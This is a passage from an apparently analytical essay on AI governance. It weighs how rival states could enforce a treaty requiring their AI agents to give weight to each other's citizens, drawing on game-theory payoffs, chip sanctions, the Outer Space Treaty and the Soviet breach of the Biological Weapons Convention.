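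Of the four means, only this one is designed for the way an AI behaves, so it fits a rule about loyalties best, though it fits specific versions of the rule better than broad ones. An agent can refuse to cut off power to a foreign hospital if the treaty lists that as serious harm. But if a clause told it to weigh everyone's interests equally, it would have to decide, thousands of times a day, questions the two governments never agreed on. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss whether agents could apply the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or whether a treaty might need its own arbitrators.

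This kind of obedience prevents breaches but doesn't punish them. A government can still replace an agent that follows the treaty with one that doesn't, so its rival needs a way to confirm which agent is in use. The design can, however, make cheating slower, more expensive and harder to pass off as an accident. If preparing a partisan replacement reduced a state's payoff by 1, the lowest δ at which the agreement holds would fall from 0.5 to about 0.33, assuming cheating is discovered promptly.

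The treaty would also have to settle what happens after a breach. Under international law, an injured state may sometimes suspend its own obligations. An agent that kept obeying the treaty while its rival cheated would leave its own people with a payoff of 0. But if its government could declare on its own that the rival had cheated, the government could free the agent from the treaty whenever it wanted. Someone both sides accept therefore has to decide whether a breach occurred, which requires a limited form of the shared authority that rival states lack.

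### Chips and trade

Sanctions reduce what a state gets after it is caught cheating. In the repeated game, a penalty worth 1 per period has the same effect as withdrawing a benefit worth 1 per period. Sanctions depend on the target needing something from the punishing state that it can't easily get elsewhere.

Control over advanced chips is the obvious candidate for enforcing the commitment. Hendrycks and colleagues would license every sale, send officers to check that chips are where the buyer declared, and ban further shipments to offenders. Chips could also detect their approximate location and shut down if moved to a forbidden country. They propose this to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, but a supplier could use the same system against a rival. China is unlikely to make itself vulnerable in this way. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia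 over suspected back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market.

A state can't threaten a punishment that it is already imposing. The United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips long before any AI agreement existed to enforce. Those controls could support a universalist norm only if the United States offered to relax them and then threatened to bring them back. China also has leverage. Its restrictions on rare earth exports in 2025 forced some foreign car factories to stop production. Each side can therefore threaten the other, but each is also trying to end its dependence before the other exploits it.

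If a state exceeds a limit on computing power, cutting off its chip supply both punishes the breach and makes it harder to continue. But if a state has secretly retrained a model, it can keep running the model on chips it already owns, so the cutoff only punishes the breach, and takes years to have much effect. It also requires other countries to join in. Dutch and Taiwanese companies supply essential parts of the chip industry, and their governments would want persuasive evidence before giving up sales. Satellite pictures of an undeclared data centre might persuade them, but a statistical difference between an AI's answers about Americans and its answers about Chinese people probably would not.

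Governments that buy AI may have more influence over whose interests it serves than governments that supply chips. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that middle powers could allow only AI agents that meet certain standards into their markets. A country that found that a foreign model served its citizens badly could exclude it without going to war or proving what any government had intended. This would put pressure on companies that sell AI, but not on a rival's armed forces.

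### A weapons ban and a promise in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a useful test because Cold War rivals agreed in it to both a universalist promise and a narrow ban. Article I requires states to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". Article IV bans them from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit.

The ban has held fairly well. Nobody is known to have placed a nuclear weapon in orbit, and when questions arose about two weapons, governments at least knew what they were arguing about. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested the treaty's limits with a missile that could enter a low orbit and come down before completing a circuit, and the United States accepted that this did not break the treaty. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied it,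 then vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban.

The promise to benefit all countries has been much harder to apply, because nobody can name an act that would clearly break it. The 1979 Moon Agreement was an attempt to make it more specific. It called the Moon's resources the common heritage of mankind and planned a system to share them, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they mine in space, and the United States maintains that this is compatible with the 1967 treaty. A 1996 UN declaration left states free to decide all aspects of their cooperation in space. Countries do share weather data and navigation signals, but they might well have done so without Article I.

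A promise that AI will weigh everyone's interests, with no stated weight and no list of forbidden acts, would probably fail too. A ban on using AI to disable hospitals has a better chance. Article IV was an easy test, though, because bombs in orbit would have been expensive and less accurate than the missiles both sides already had, so neither gave up much. Compliance was also easier to check, since telescopes and radar can track an object in orbit but can't show whose interests an AI serves.

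### The treaty that the Soviet Union broke

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how hard a ban can be to enforce when violations are easy to hide. It bans the weapons outright but has no inspections. States can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through an organisation called Biopreparat that claimed to do civilian research. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted it in 1992.

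The convention came into force in 1975, so the Soviet Union kept most of the secret for 14 years. If a year counts as one period, a breach that lasts that long benefits a state unless it values each year at more than about 95 per cent of the one before. As its suspicion grew, the United States did not punish the Soviet Union by rebuilding its own biological weapons, because it saw little military use for them. Richard Nixon had given them up for the same reason in 1969, before there was any treaty.

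Retaliation is a more promising deterrent for AI than for germ weapons, because a threat to turn partisan in return is far more believable than a threat to go back to germ warfare. A partisan AI also has to act to be of any use. Germ weapons can be stored undetected for decades, but an AI that favours one side in trade or cyber operations makes thousands of decisions, and the victims may eventually notice a pattern.

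In other respects AI is a harder case than germ weapons. Biopreparat needed factories and a large staff, any of whom might defect, while a small team could retrain a copy of a model. A partisan copy kept for emergencies would leave no more trace than a stored germ weapon until someone switched it on. The Soviet programme could not have won the Cold War in a month. If a hidden AI could win a similar rivalry that quickly, discovering it after 14 years, or even after one, would come too late.

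AI might also supply some of what was missing in 1972. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that artificial general intelligence could help monitor arms agreements and let countries make binding commitments they can't make today. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine AI inspectors that examine a site and report only whether it complies. None of these systems exists yet, and each government would first have to trust the inspector's loyalties.

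### Who has to join

The Outer Space Treaty came into force once five governments had ratified it, including the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain. An agreement on whose interests AI should weigh could begin with two. If the United States and China each make their AI give weight to the other's people, both can gain regardless of what other countries do. A limit on the pace of AI development needs wider participation, because one capable state outside it can force everyone else to speed up. The two countries would have to apply the norm to the AI they use as well as the AI they build, since otherwise either could use a partisan system built by an ally.

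More members would help with enforcement if they all punished a state that cheated on any one of them. Suppose five equal states deal with one another in pairs, each pair has the payoffs in the original table, and one state cheats on a single partner. If only the victim punishes it, the agreement holds when δ is at least 0.5. If all four of the others punish it, the cheater gains 2 once and then loses 8 in every later period, so a δ of 0.2 is enough. Extra members don't help against a state that cheats on all four at once, because it gains 8 once and then loses 8 in every later period, which brings the threshold back to 0.5.

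States with no powerful AI have little to fear from punishment in kind, and would want something for joining, as the non-nuclear states did in 1968. The leading powers have their own reasons to offer them access to AI. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that a UN advisory body favours wider access for development and self-determination, while officials in the Trump administration see it as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. If the United States shares its models to keep a country away from China, it will hesitate to cut that country off for breaking the norm, because China would gladly supply models instead.

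### What happens when a state leaves

Most arms treaties let states withdraw. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. It had built up much of its nuclear knowledge while it was a member.

Open withdrawal does far less damage than secret cheating. A state that gives notice never gets the payoff of 5, because its rivals can make their own AI partisan the day it leaves. Its payoff falls from 3 to 1. An easy, public way to withdraw may therefore make the agreement safer, because a government that no longer wants it can leave instead of cheating. The notice period has to be at least as long as the other states need to prepare. For a limit on computing power, that could be years, because they would have to build data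 centres. For a commitment about whose interests AI serves, it might be only weeks, if governments keep the ability to retrain their systems.

If one state leaves a pact on the pace of AI, the other members may have to abandon the pact and race. Under a universalist norm, they can respond to the leaver alone by having their AIs stop giving weight to its people while still protecting the people of the other members. In the five-state example, the leaver would lose 2 in its dealings with each of the other four states, a total of 8 per period, while each of them would lose only 2. The agreement could survive a member's departure, although its AI would then weigh the interests of the remaining members' people rather than everyone's.

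None of this restrains a state that leaves because it is about to win. The four remaining members could withdraw their benefits, stop trading with it and turn their AIs against it, but it might judge that these losses wouldn't matter for long. Only the threat of sabotage is meant to deter such a state, and it is also the threat most likely to start the war the agreement was supposed to prevent.
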